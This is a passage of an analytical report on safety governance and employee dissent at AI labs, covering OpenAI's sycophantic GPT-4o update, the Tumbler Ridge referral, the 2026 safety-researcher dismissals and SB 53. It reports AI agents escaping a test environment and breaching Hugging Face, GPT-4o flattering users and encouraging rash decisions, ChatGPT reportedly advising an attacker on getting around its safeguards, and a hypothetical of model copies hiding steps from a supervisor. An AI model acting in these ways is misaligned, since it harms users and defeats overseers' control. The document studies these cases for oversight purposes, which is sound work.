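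In a May 2026 announcement about legal compliance, OpenAI wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). In the 2025 version, the company had also said that it expected to update the framework before any model reached a Critical threshold. But in August 2026 it was rewriting the framework after concluding that a forthcoming model, Astra, might already have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and kept its largest planned training run on hold. *Path to Astra*, which OpenAI published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first.

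The threshold therefore did delay work on a valuable model. But another unreleased model had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because the company had underestimated its capabilities. Who now does the work required by the framework is also disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

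### The flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and some relied on it for personal advice.

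A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave an unusually frank account of the launch. When OpenAI trains a model, it scores the model's answers in several ways and adjusts the model to give more answers that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations, and gave it fresher data. Each change looked helpful by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main score, which had been keeping flattery in check.

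The company then reviewed the update. Automated tests of the model's knowledge and behaviour generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, which was not the problem here. Finally, experienced staff talked to the model, a step OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour felt slightly off.

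None of these testers explicitly reported the fault, flattery, though some were more concerned about a change in the model's tone and style. OpenAI had been discussing flattery as a risk for some time, but none of its launch tests measured it. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance on AI, but that work was not yet part of the launch process. The testers therefore had only their impressions to set against the figures held by the people in favour of launching.

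OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags" of its testers. OpenAI launched it because users in the trial had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was that OpenAI trusted the automated tests and user trials over its testers.

The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI judges such trials partly by the ratings people give, and it had just trained the model on the same kind of rating. A model that has learned to please people will tend to get good ratings from them. The testers were the only reviewers whose judgement did not depend on those ratings, so when they disagreed with the figures, OpenAI had reason to examine the figures more closely.

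Instead of launching or cancelling the update, OpenAI could have waited a few days and asked the testers what exactly felt off. A tester could then have given the model a list of bad ideas and counted how often it praised them. This would have measured what the testers had only sensed, and the delay would have done little harm, because nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the update was urgent.

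By Sunday 27 April, the problem was clear. That night, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The Preparedness Framework probably would not have prevented the launch. On 15 April, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the framework's tracked dangers because that category did not fit the new criteria. The timing looks bad, but the framework is for testing what a model can do, and GPT-4o's fault was in how it usually behaved. An update that made a model more flattering but not much more capable would not normally need the advisory group's review.

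### New rules for launches

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI announced several changes to its launch process:

- Problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, can now block a launch. OpenAI committed to blocking launches on the strength of qualitative concerns even when the results of user trials look good.
- Spot checks and hands-on testing count for more in the final decision.
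- Some updates go first to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- Tests for flattery become part of the launch process, and OpenAI will improve its other automated tests and user trials.
- OpenAI will check more thoroughly whether its models follow its published principles for their behaviour.
- The company will announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

The first change matters most for dissent. Under the old process, managers could discuss a tester's unease but treated it as too weak to outweigh good figures. Now it can be enough to stop a launch, though testers still have no veto. Somebody has to weigh their unease against the figures, and that person may also want to meet a launch date.

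It is not publicly clear whether OpenAI kept these rules. It announced them in a post on its website 17 days after publishing its 2025 framework, which does not include them. The best evidence that it kept them would be a launch it delayed because its testers were uneasy, even though the figures were good. A company has little reason to publicise such a delay, so the lack of a known example does not show that OpenAI dropped the rules.

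### The account that OpenAI did not report

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account of a teenage user in Canada who had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police, as the Wall Street Journal first reported in February 2026. OpenAI banned the account but did not contact the police. A spokesperson later said the activity had not met the company's threshold of a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*.

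Summaries of the Journal's report differ on who made the decision. Israel National News says some employees urged the company to notify the authorities and its leaders decided against it, and The Decoder also attributes the decision to management. But according to Fortune (2026), the dozen employees themselves debated whether to notify the authorities and decided against it. If the leaders overruled a group that wanted to call the police, they settled the dispute by rank and used the threshold as their reason. If the employees applied the threshold and most of them agreed, the case looks much more like a decision on the evidence.

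On 10 February 2026 the user shot and killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at its secondary school, and then killed herself. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the attack (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026). In April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised to the town in a letter.

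There are no official findings yet on whether OpenAI should have made the call. British Columbia's privacy commissioner is investigating, but OpenAI has gone to court to challenge an order to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). Witnesses to the shooting filed 30 new lawsuits in September, and the province's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). In November the company asked a judge to dismiss the lawsuits and keep the chat records sealed. It argued that conversations with AI deserve the same free-speech protection as books and video games (McIntyre, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, 2026).

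The records matter because "described gun violence" could refer to anything from a crime story to a plan. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* mentions a magazine report that ChatGPT had advised the attacker on how to get around its safeguards to obtain information about violent scenarios. If OpenAI's staff had seen exchanges like that by June 2025, they had a stronger reason to call the police than the brief public descriptions suggest.

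### The case for a high threshold

BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* describes the issue as a balance between public safety and people's privacy from corporate and government surveillance. The case for privacy is strong, even after eight deaths. People write about violence because they are working on a novel, playing a game or trying to understand the news. Some have frightening thoughts they would never act on, and may be less willing to seek help if they expect a chatbot to report them. A visit from armed officers can itself end badly, especially if the person is in a mental health crisis.

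The numbers are also unfavourable, because very few people who write alarming things go on to kill anyone. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company reviews 5,000 accounts with violent messages and that five of the users will eventually attack someone. Its reviewers are very good. They pick out four of the five future attackers and wrongly suspect only 5 percent of the other users. They would then report about 254 people to the police, 250 of whom would never have attacked anyone. The probability that a given report concerned a future attacker would be

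4/254 ≈ 0.016,

or about one in 64.

Most people would not call a one in 64 chance a credible and imminent risk, but if the danger is a mass shooting, many would think it enough to justify a careful police visit. Two people could accept every figure in the example and still disagree about whether to call the police, much as Challenger's managers and engineers could have agreed on a 13 percent risk and disagreed about the launch.

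The word "imminent" probably made a large difference. The attack took place eight months after OpenAI banned the account. Unless the user had postponed an earlier plan, OpenAI could have applied its criterion correctly and still missed a future killer. An attack prepared over many months becomes imminent only near the end. By then the company may have banned the account, which leaves it no new messages there to review.

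OpenAI required less evidence to ban the account than to report it to the police. It had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities", according to AP's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*. It makes sense to require more evidence for the more intrusive step, but a ban mainly stops someone from using ChatGPT, and a dangerous person remains dangerous without it. A company could add a step between the two, such as asking an outside specialist in violence prevention to review the messages before it closes the case.

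### What OpenAI changed after the attack

OpenAI announced on 30 October that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) summarises the new restrictions announced at the same time. ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. If recent chats showed warning signs of violence, it would also be more cautious with information that someone could misuse. OpenAI was working on applying this extra caution to users it believed were under 18, even without warning signs, and on letting ChatGPT end conversations in which someone seemed fixated on violence.

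The number of referrals does not show whether OpenAI had lowered its threshold. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave no baseline. It also gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell how many referrals concerned threats of violence or how many proved useful. The company has promised to publish a Community Safety Report in 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. That report would be more informative if it included the cases that staff considered but did not refer.

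Most of the October measures change what ChatGPT tells people. They could make it less useful to someone planning an attack, but they would not settle a disagreement among a dozen employees about whether to report a user. Settling that depends much more on how the referral criterion is worded and who applies it.

### Different obstacles, different remedies

The GPT-4o testers lacked the kind of evidence that carried weight in the launch process. They could have produced it with more work, and a simple count of the model's flattering answers might have changed the decision. In the Tumbler Ridge case, more evidence might have made no difference. Even if everyone in the discussion had agreed that the messages were disturbing and that the user might one day hurt someone, the criterion would still have counted against a report because the danger did not seem imminent.

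OpenAI could largely fix the first problem itself by adding a test for flattery and giving more weight to its testers. But better procedures can't remove the trade-off in setting the referral threshold. Lowering it means more police visits to people who have done nothing wrong, and raising it means more missed attackers. Most of the people affected are outside the company, including users, their families and the police, which is a good reason to debate the threshold in public.

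Mistakes were also easier to correct in the decision about the update than in the one about the police. OpenAI could withdraw the update within days, though it could not undo any harm to people who had already acted on the model's advice. A mistake about involving the police is hard to reverse either way, because a needless visit can damage a family's trust and a missed attack can kill people.

In both cases the people who wanted more caution now look right, but the outcomes alone don't show that their evidence was strong. OpenAI had released several major updates to GPT-4o before the one that failed, and outsiders don't know how often testers felt uneasy about a version that turned out to be fine. If they felt that way about every release, managers could have learned very little from the testers' remark. Similarly, the public has heard about one account that OpenAI did not report and almost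 nothing about similar accounts whose owners never hurt anyone.

A fairer way to assess the referral decision would be to take all the accounts that staff considered reporting in mid-2025 and test whether a reviewer who did not know what happened next could have picked this one out. This test would still be imperfect, because a police visit that prevents an attack looks the same afterwards as a visit to someone harmless.

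Of the two decisions, the launch of the update is easier to fault without hindsight. OpenAI knew that its testers disagreed with its figures, and waiting a few days to find out why would have done it little harm. Judging the referral decision requires knowing what the messages said, and Global News reported that OpenAI has now lost its bid to keep them secret.

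## The 2026 dismissals at OpenAI and other disputes that became public

Outsiders learned of the arguments inside OpenAI over the flattering update and the Canadian user's account only afterwards. In October 2026, a dispute became public while both sides were still making their case. OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had objected to how he communicated with an outside evaluator. Outsiders cannot yet tell whether OpenAI enforced a reasonable rule or punished people it found inconvenient. Its remaining staff may not know either, and they have to decide what they can safely say to evaluators.

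### The exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. Anyone who did not sign within 60 days could lose their vested equity, the profit-sharing units they had already earned. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from the annual events where they could sell their units, which gave even those who kept their units a reason to stay on good terms with the company. After reporters revealed the terms, Sam Altman apologised. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released most former employees from the ban on criticism.

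OpenAI did not have to enforce these terms to discourage former employees from speaking out. A former employee with concerns to report would have weighed a large personal loss against an uncertain public benefit, and many people in that position would keep quiet.

On 4 June 2024, current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". In a passage that Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024) reproduces, they wrote that AI companies know a great deal about the risks of their systems but have only weak obligations to tell governments and none to tell the public. They argued that employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, but that broad confidentiality agreements stop them. The full letter, which VentureBeat printed, added that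 ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. Ruth's warning, in the invented case, is about a risk that is not yet regulated.

OpenAI agreed in its reply that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The company later set out its rules in a Raising Concerns Policy. OpenAI (2026) summarised the latest revision in January, and the summary meets some of the letter's four requests better than others.

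| What the letter asked companies to do | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|
| Stop using agreements that bar criticism over risks, and stop threatening vested pay | OpenAI abandoned its exit terms in May 2024 |
| Provide an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert body | Employees can use an anonymous line to the company's own staff, who may pass some issues to the board's Audit Committee. They can also go to government agencies |
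| Support open criticism, including in public, as long as employees protect trade secrets | The policy protects the right to raise issues, including about AI safety. The summary names internal routes and government agencies |
| Refrain from retaliating against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | Employees may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects |

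The policy also prohibits harassment and retaliation against people who raise concerns. But it distinguishes raising a concern from revealing a trade secret, and a safety researcher may find it hard to raise a concern without revealing one. Evidence that a model is dangerous often consists of test results for an unreleased product or details of how the company trained it. If Ruth wanted an outside expert to check her eleven examples, she would have to explain how her lab's model divides a task among copies of itself, which the lab might well consider a trade secret. She could raise her concern without those details, but the expert would then have little to examine.

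### How the dismissals unfolded

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) released a letter to OpenAI about that investigation. It cited a New York Times report that the company had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data from only one week of the agents' operation. On 12 September Altman promised that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Ten days later, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported that OpenAI had published seven principles for outside assessors. One was that the company should have time to fix what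 assessors found before they published it.

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. Its sources said OpenAI had accused the researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI's statement that day was less specific. The company said an investigation had confirmed that the three "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and it described a pattern of misconduct (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*).

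A week later, the researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They addressed it to three bodies responsible for safety at OpenAI: the board's Safety and Security Committee, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council.

OpenAI said publicly the next morning that the dismissals "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out" and that it had never dismissed an employee for raising concerns. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company also said its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had disclosed. In the same statement, it praised their contributions and their willingness to challenge ideas.

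### What each researcher says happened

The three did different jobs, and their accounts describe quite different conduct.

| | Work at OpenAI | Own account of the conduct in question |
|---|---|---|
| Tomek Korbak | Studied whether people can monitor a model by reading its written reasoning; technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation | Communicated closely with METR, and tried to follow company policies that were still changing |
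| Mikita Balesni | Tested models for harmful goals and worked on the same investigation; led work with other companies on keeping models monitorable | Shared materials outside the company after removing sensitive details, and kept managers informed |
| Jasmine Wang | Co-led the programme that writes safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough | Accidentally opened a sensitive email in an executive's account |

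Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave its reason orally, not in writing, and that the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job", he added in a post that Forlini (2026) quotes in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. According to the joint letter, the investigation was unprecedented and OpenAI was developing its internal policies for it "in real time".

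Balesni was trying to get several companies to promise not to build models that people cannot monitor. The letter says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives and understood that senior people at OpenAI supported it. He believes OpenAI fired the three "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation".

Wang had permission to access an executive's email for recruiting. According to the letter, she asked the IT department to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but IT did not. Her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own. She says she opened the sensitive email by mistake, told the executive within minutes, and again asked IT to remove the access.

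The researchers also deny two rumours in the letter. The first is that they were the source for an article that The Information, a technology news site, published on 1 September about a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model that might make the model harder to monitor. They say the article undermined their own work. The second is an allegation about a shared board-level memo. They say nobody at OpenAI raised it with them, so they had no chance to respond.

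Their requests in the letter concerned OpenAI's future conduct more than their own cases, and they did not ask for their jobs back. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside auditors, to avoid developments that make models harder to monitor, to protect open discussion between its researchers and outside safety groups, and to set clear rules on how staff may work with those groups.

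### What is agreed, disputed and unknown

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three researchers around the start of October, that it cited their handling of sensitive information as the reason, and that Korbak's job included working with outside evaluators. The researchers also acknowledge the basic conduct, including that Balesni shared edited materials and that Wang opened the email.

OpenAI and the letter give different accounts of the rules. OpenAI wrote that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", in a statement quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). According to the letter, the policies were still taking shape, and conduct that was normal one month became grounds for sudden dismissal the next. Both accounts could be partly true, because a company can have a clear general rule against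 sharing secrets but no clear rule about what its contact person may tell an evaluator it has hired.

Korbak says OpenAI gave his communication with METR as the reason for dismissing him, but Forlini reports that the company did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI has not said what information it accuses the three of mishandling, who received it, which policies it applied or whether the disclosures caused any harm. It is also not public whether the three safety bodies have examined the dismissals. The researchers' accounts are detailed but favour the researchers, who may not know everything the investigators found. OpenAI may have good reasons to withhold details, such as the privacy of former employees and the risk of a lawsuit. But its assurance that there was more to the story cannot be assessed until somebody outside the company sees the evidence.

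### How a legitimate confidentiality rule can deter warnings

An AI lab needs to keep some information secret. An outsider who learned how to disable a model's safeguards could use the model to cause harm, and a competitor or a foreign government could copy a valuable training method. Outside evaluators such as METR need confidentiality rules too, because a lab will show METR its most sensitive records only if it trusts METR and the staff who handle them. OpenAI would have had a good reason to dismiss an employee who deliberately gave away such material, even if the employee was also a sincere critic of the company.

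A reasonable rule can still deter useful warnings if people can't tell where it applies. People who could lose their jobs for breaking a vague rule tend to avoid anything close to a violation, including conversations the company would have allowed. The most exposed are those whose daily work comes close to what the rule forbids.

Suppose, with invented figures, that an employee sends 40 messages a year to an outside evaluator, and that managers might later judge any one of them a breach, with a probability of 1 in 100. If the risks are independent, the probability of at least one breach in the year is

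1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 0.33,

or about one in three. An engineer who writes to the evaluator once has a risk of 1 percent. A careful employee in the first job would send fewer messages, leave out details or copy in a lawyer, and any of these could slow an investigation that depends on frank answers.

The dismissals could have a chilling effect on staff even if OpenAI acted properly. Korbak and colleagues wrote that everyone at the company was now "left guessing where the line is". Wang said that staff who raise concerns or work closely with outside groups could be next. These are the views of people who had just lost their jobs, and OpenAI has not published a survey of its staff. Still, the NRC's enforcement office had warned of the same effect among its own staff.

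OpenAI could reduce this effect without reopening the three cases. It could publish examples of what staff may tell an evaluator, name someone who can approve borderline messages within a day, and promise not to punish anyone who relied on that approval. The letter's request for clear rules on outside collaboration is consistent with these steps, and granting it would also help OpenAI enforce its secrecy rules.

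### Telling enforcement from retaliation

The useful test is whether OpenAI would also have dismissed an employee who had done the same thing but had never criticised the company. Showing that the dismissed employee broke the rules is not enough, because a manager can use a real breach as an excuse to remove a critic.

Records of similar cases would therefore be the best evidence. Large companies routinely exchange confidential information with suppliers, customers and investors, and some employees send too much. If OpenAI normally dismisses people for such mistakes, the three were treated like everyone else, but if salespeople usually get a warning while safety researchers lose their jobs, that would suggest retaliation.

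An investigation can also be unfair because of whom it targets, even if its findings are accurate. A company may have an ordinary reason to look for the source of a leak, such as the one behind the September article, but if investigators search only the messages of people who have annoyed management, they will probably find something. It would help to know who ordered OpenAI's investigation, when it began and how many employees it covered.

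Some of the researchers' claims would be easy to check. The IT department should have a record of Wang's request to remove her access to the executive's email, and the executive would know how soon she reported opening the message. Balesni's managers could say what they knew about the materials he shared. METR could compare what Korbak sent with what OpenAI had authorised it to receive. An independent reviewer could carry out these checks in private, without requiring OpenAI to publish a trade secret.

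OpenAI had a similar dispute in 2024, when it dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner for allegedly leaking information. He had written a memo criticising the company's security and shared it with the board after a serious incident. By his account, as Mowshowitz relates in *OpenAI #8*, the personnel department gave him an official warning for sharing the memo, and OpenAI later told him that the memo was why it was dismissing him rather than warning him again. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. If his account is accurate, it would almost settle the comparison test, since the company would have admitted that the penalty depended on the memo. Nobody has published a comparable statement about the 2026 dismissals.

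The timing of the later case is suggestive but weak evidence because it fits two explanations. The dismissals came soon after a senator's critical letter and Altman's promise of access, when OpenAI had reasons to resent close contact with evaluators. They also came soon after a damaging leak, when it had reasons to enforce its secrecy rules more strictly.

### Outside assessors after October

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to stop working with METR or to restrict outside auditors. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research (which Balesni had helped to found), Goodfire (which studies the inner workings of AI models) and Transluce.

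METR's place on the list is some evidence against the idea that OpenAI wanted to punish contact with METR. METR is due to look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), including failures that the company's own monitors may have missed. METR can set its own priorities within agreed limits.

The fear of restricted access was better founded. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's Slack messages. If Apollo's team is contacted by an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

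That condition would make it hard for Ruth to take her concern to an assessor in confidence. She could ask OpenAI's permission, but someone with a half-formed worry may not want the company to know about it before an expert has judged whether it is worth pursuing. The condition also removes part of the benefit of having outsiders in the building. Von Arx said conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots, and evaluators cannot know which employees to ask about a danger they have not thought of.

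The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also limit what Apollo can publish. Apollo may not use information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This guards against employees' mistakes and the unfair damage a published rumour could do, but it will keep most informal information from staff out of Apollo's reports. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

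Korbak called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly retreating from. Mowshowitz agreed that the programme fell short of the pledge, but welcomed it because OpenAI had voluntarily chosen credible partners. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. The next phase would help staff most if it let them approach an assessor without going through the company first.

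### An open letter and a resignation

Other employees have expressed dissent in ways that no safety framework provides for. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. Korbak and colleagues report 394 signatories from OpenAI and credit Wang with coining the term "pacing".

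The signatories were asking for coordination among competitors and governments. They could not get that through one company's internal channels, such as OpenAI's anonymous line or comments on Anthropic's Risk Report, so they had a good reason to go public even if their own managers were sympathetic.

The form of the letter also gave its signatories some protection, because a company can dismiss three people much more easily than 394, and the request contained no trade secrets. But a letter that more than a thousand people from rival companies can sign has to be general. It can express how worried they are, but not include test results or describe what any particular model did. Confidentiality rules encourage this kind of general public dissent, so outsiders may learn that insiders are alarmed without being able to judge whether the alarm is justified.

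Company leaders came to support part of the request. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call. The letter alone does not explain their support, because the Hugging Face incident had become public in the same month and had started a separate debate about slowing down. Agreeing also put these executives at relatively little disadvantage while the proposal would bind their competitors too. In November Amodei set out possible legislation, including mandatory risk assessments and outside testing, but opposed a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, criticized Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December.

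Jacob Coxon dissented by resigning from Anthropic in September. After resigning, he no longer had to fear dismissal, and Anthropic's promise about non-disparagement agreements covers former employees. People who left OpenAI before May 2024 had no such promise and could lose money they had already earned.

Resigning has drawbacks for the argument as well as for the person. Someone who leaves loses access to new evidence, can no longer comment on draft Risk Reports, and usually still has a duty to keep the company's secrets. Their knowledge goes out of date, and the company can point that out. Colleagues who share the concern also lose an ally inside. Someone who signs an open letter can stay in their job and keep pressing the point in meetings.

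Unlike filing a Differing Professional Opinion at the NRC, signing a petition or resigning does not entitle anyone to a written decision, no matter how many people do it.

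## What the law requires: California, the European Union and proposals in Congress

Under SB 53, California's AI safety law, some employees who report a danger are entitled to monthly updates on their company's response. The law also makes the largest developers answerable to the state for following their own safety frameworks. European law protects more kinds of workers, and a bill in Congress would protect warnings about a wider range of dangers, but none of the three would let an employee delay a release.

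### The two kinds of report that SB 53 protects

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, in September 2025. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. A company that breaks its framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek.

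An employee can therefore report a breach of the framework as a breach of the law. California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports illegal conduct to a government agency or a superior, and SB 53 leaves that protection in place.

The second kind of report is about a danger that may not involve any breach. SB 53 protects such a report only if it comes from a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a court could read this definition to include everyone who works on information security, or only part of a safety team.

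The covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must do at least one of three things:

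- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The employee can take either kind of report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a covered colleague with the authority to investigate. The list does not include journalists or outside evaluators, so SB 53 alone would not have protected what Tomek Korbak told METR before OpenAI dismissed him.

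### What the company owes the person who reports

Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for both kinds of report. Each month, the company must tell the person who made a report how the investigation is going and what action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

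This right is stronger than the one Anthropic's policy gives staff who comment on a draft Risk Report, since nobody has to answer those comments. But it does not require the company to reach a decision or give reasons. The company could write every month that it was still investigating, while the model was already on sale.

Anyone covered can use the channel if they believe in good faith that there is a danger, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause, a higher standard. The Institute for Law & AI notes that someone who meets only the good-faith standard has no retaliation claim under this part of the law if the company discovers who they are. People with information that is informal or hard to verify are the most likely to meet only that standard.

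An employee who does meet the higher standard has a considerable advantage in court. The employee first has to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal or other penalty. The company, which holds the records of similar cases, must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. This puts into law the comparison that would help to settle the OpenAI dispute.

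A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when deciding whether to do so. An appeal does not suspend the order. An employee who wins can recover legal fees. The state's fine for retaliation is much weaker, at up to $10,000, which is 0.002 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year.

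### Which warnings fall outside the law

The wording leaves out many of the concerns that have caused disputes inside AI companies.

| Concern | Can any employee report it as a breach? | Can a covered employee report it as a catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Filters against help with biological weapons are off, although the framework promises them | Yes | Yes, if the danger is large enough |
| Copies of a model hide steps from their supervisor | Only if the framework or another duty in SB 53 applies | Possibly, but the employee must connect it to harm on the required scale |
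| Criminals could use a model as a hacking tool | Only if the company has failed to apply safeguards it promised | Not if people direct the attacks |
| A user may be planning a shooting | Unlikely | No |
| A model flatters users and encourages rash decisions | Unlikely | No |

Ruth, the researcher in the invented case, is probably a covered employee because her job is to look for dangerous behaviour. But she would need reasonable cause to believe that the omissions in her eleven examples could contribute to an incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. That is hard to show because she cannot yet reproduce the behaviour.

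Another clause may help Ruth more. A company must report to the state within 15 days if a model deceives it to subvert its monitoring, provided the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. If Ruth's examples came from ordinary work and the lab had not reported them, she could argue that it had broken the law. She would have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, but not that it harmed anyone.

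SB 53 is less likely to cover concerns about product risks. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior OpenAI safety executive whom the company dismissed in January 2026, within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Whatever the reason for her dismissal, a concern about children using a chatbot would not normally meet SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

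Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill had narrowed who was eligible for those protections. A California Legislature analysis lists the removal of contractors from the whistleblower provisions and a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The removal of contractors matters because AI companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour.

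### A broken policy that breaks no law

After vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, Newsom convened a group of experts. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in 2025, identified a gap in ordinary whistleblower law. An act can violate a company's safety policy and endanger the public without being illegal, and an employee who reports it to the government might then have no protection.

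SB 53 closes much of this gap for large developers. If such a company promised to keep its biological-weapons filters on and then left them off, an employee could report that as a violation of state law. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An employee who knows that monitoring is much weaker than the company claims may therefore have a violation to report even if the framework is vague.

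The gap remains where a company's framework omits a danger. The company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. The law would still allow a change like Anthropic's in May 2025, which excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard.

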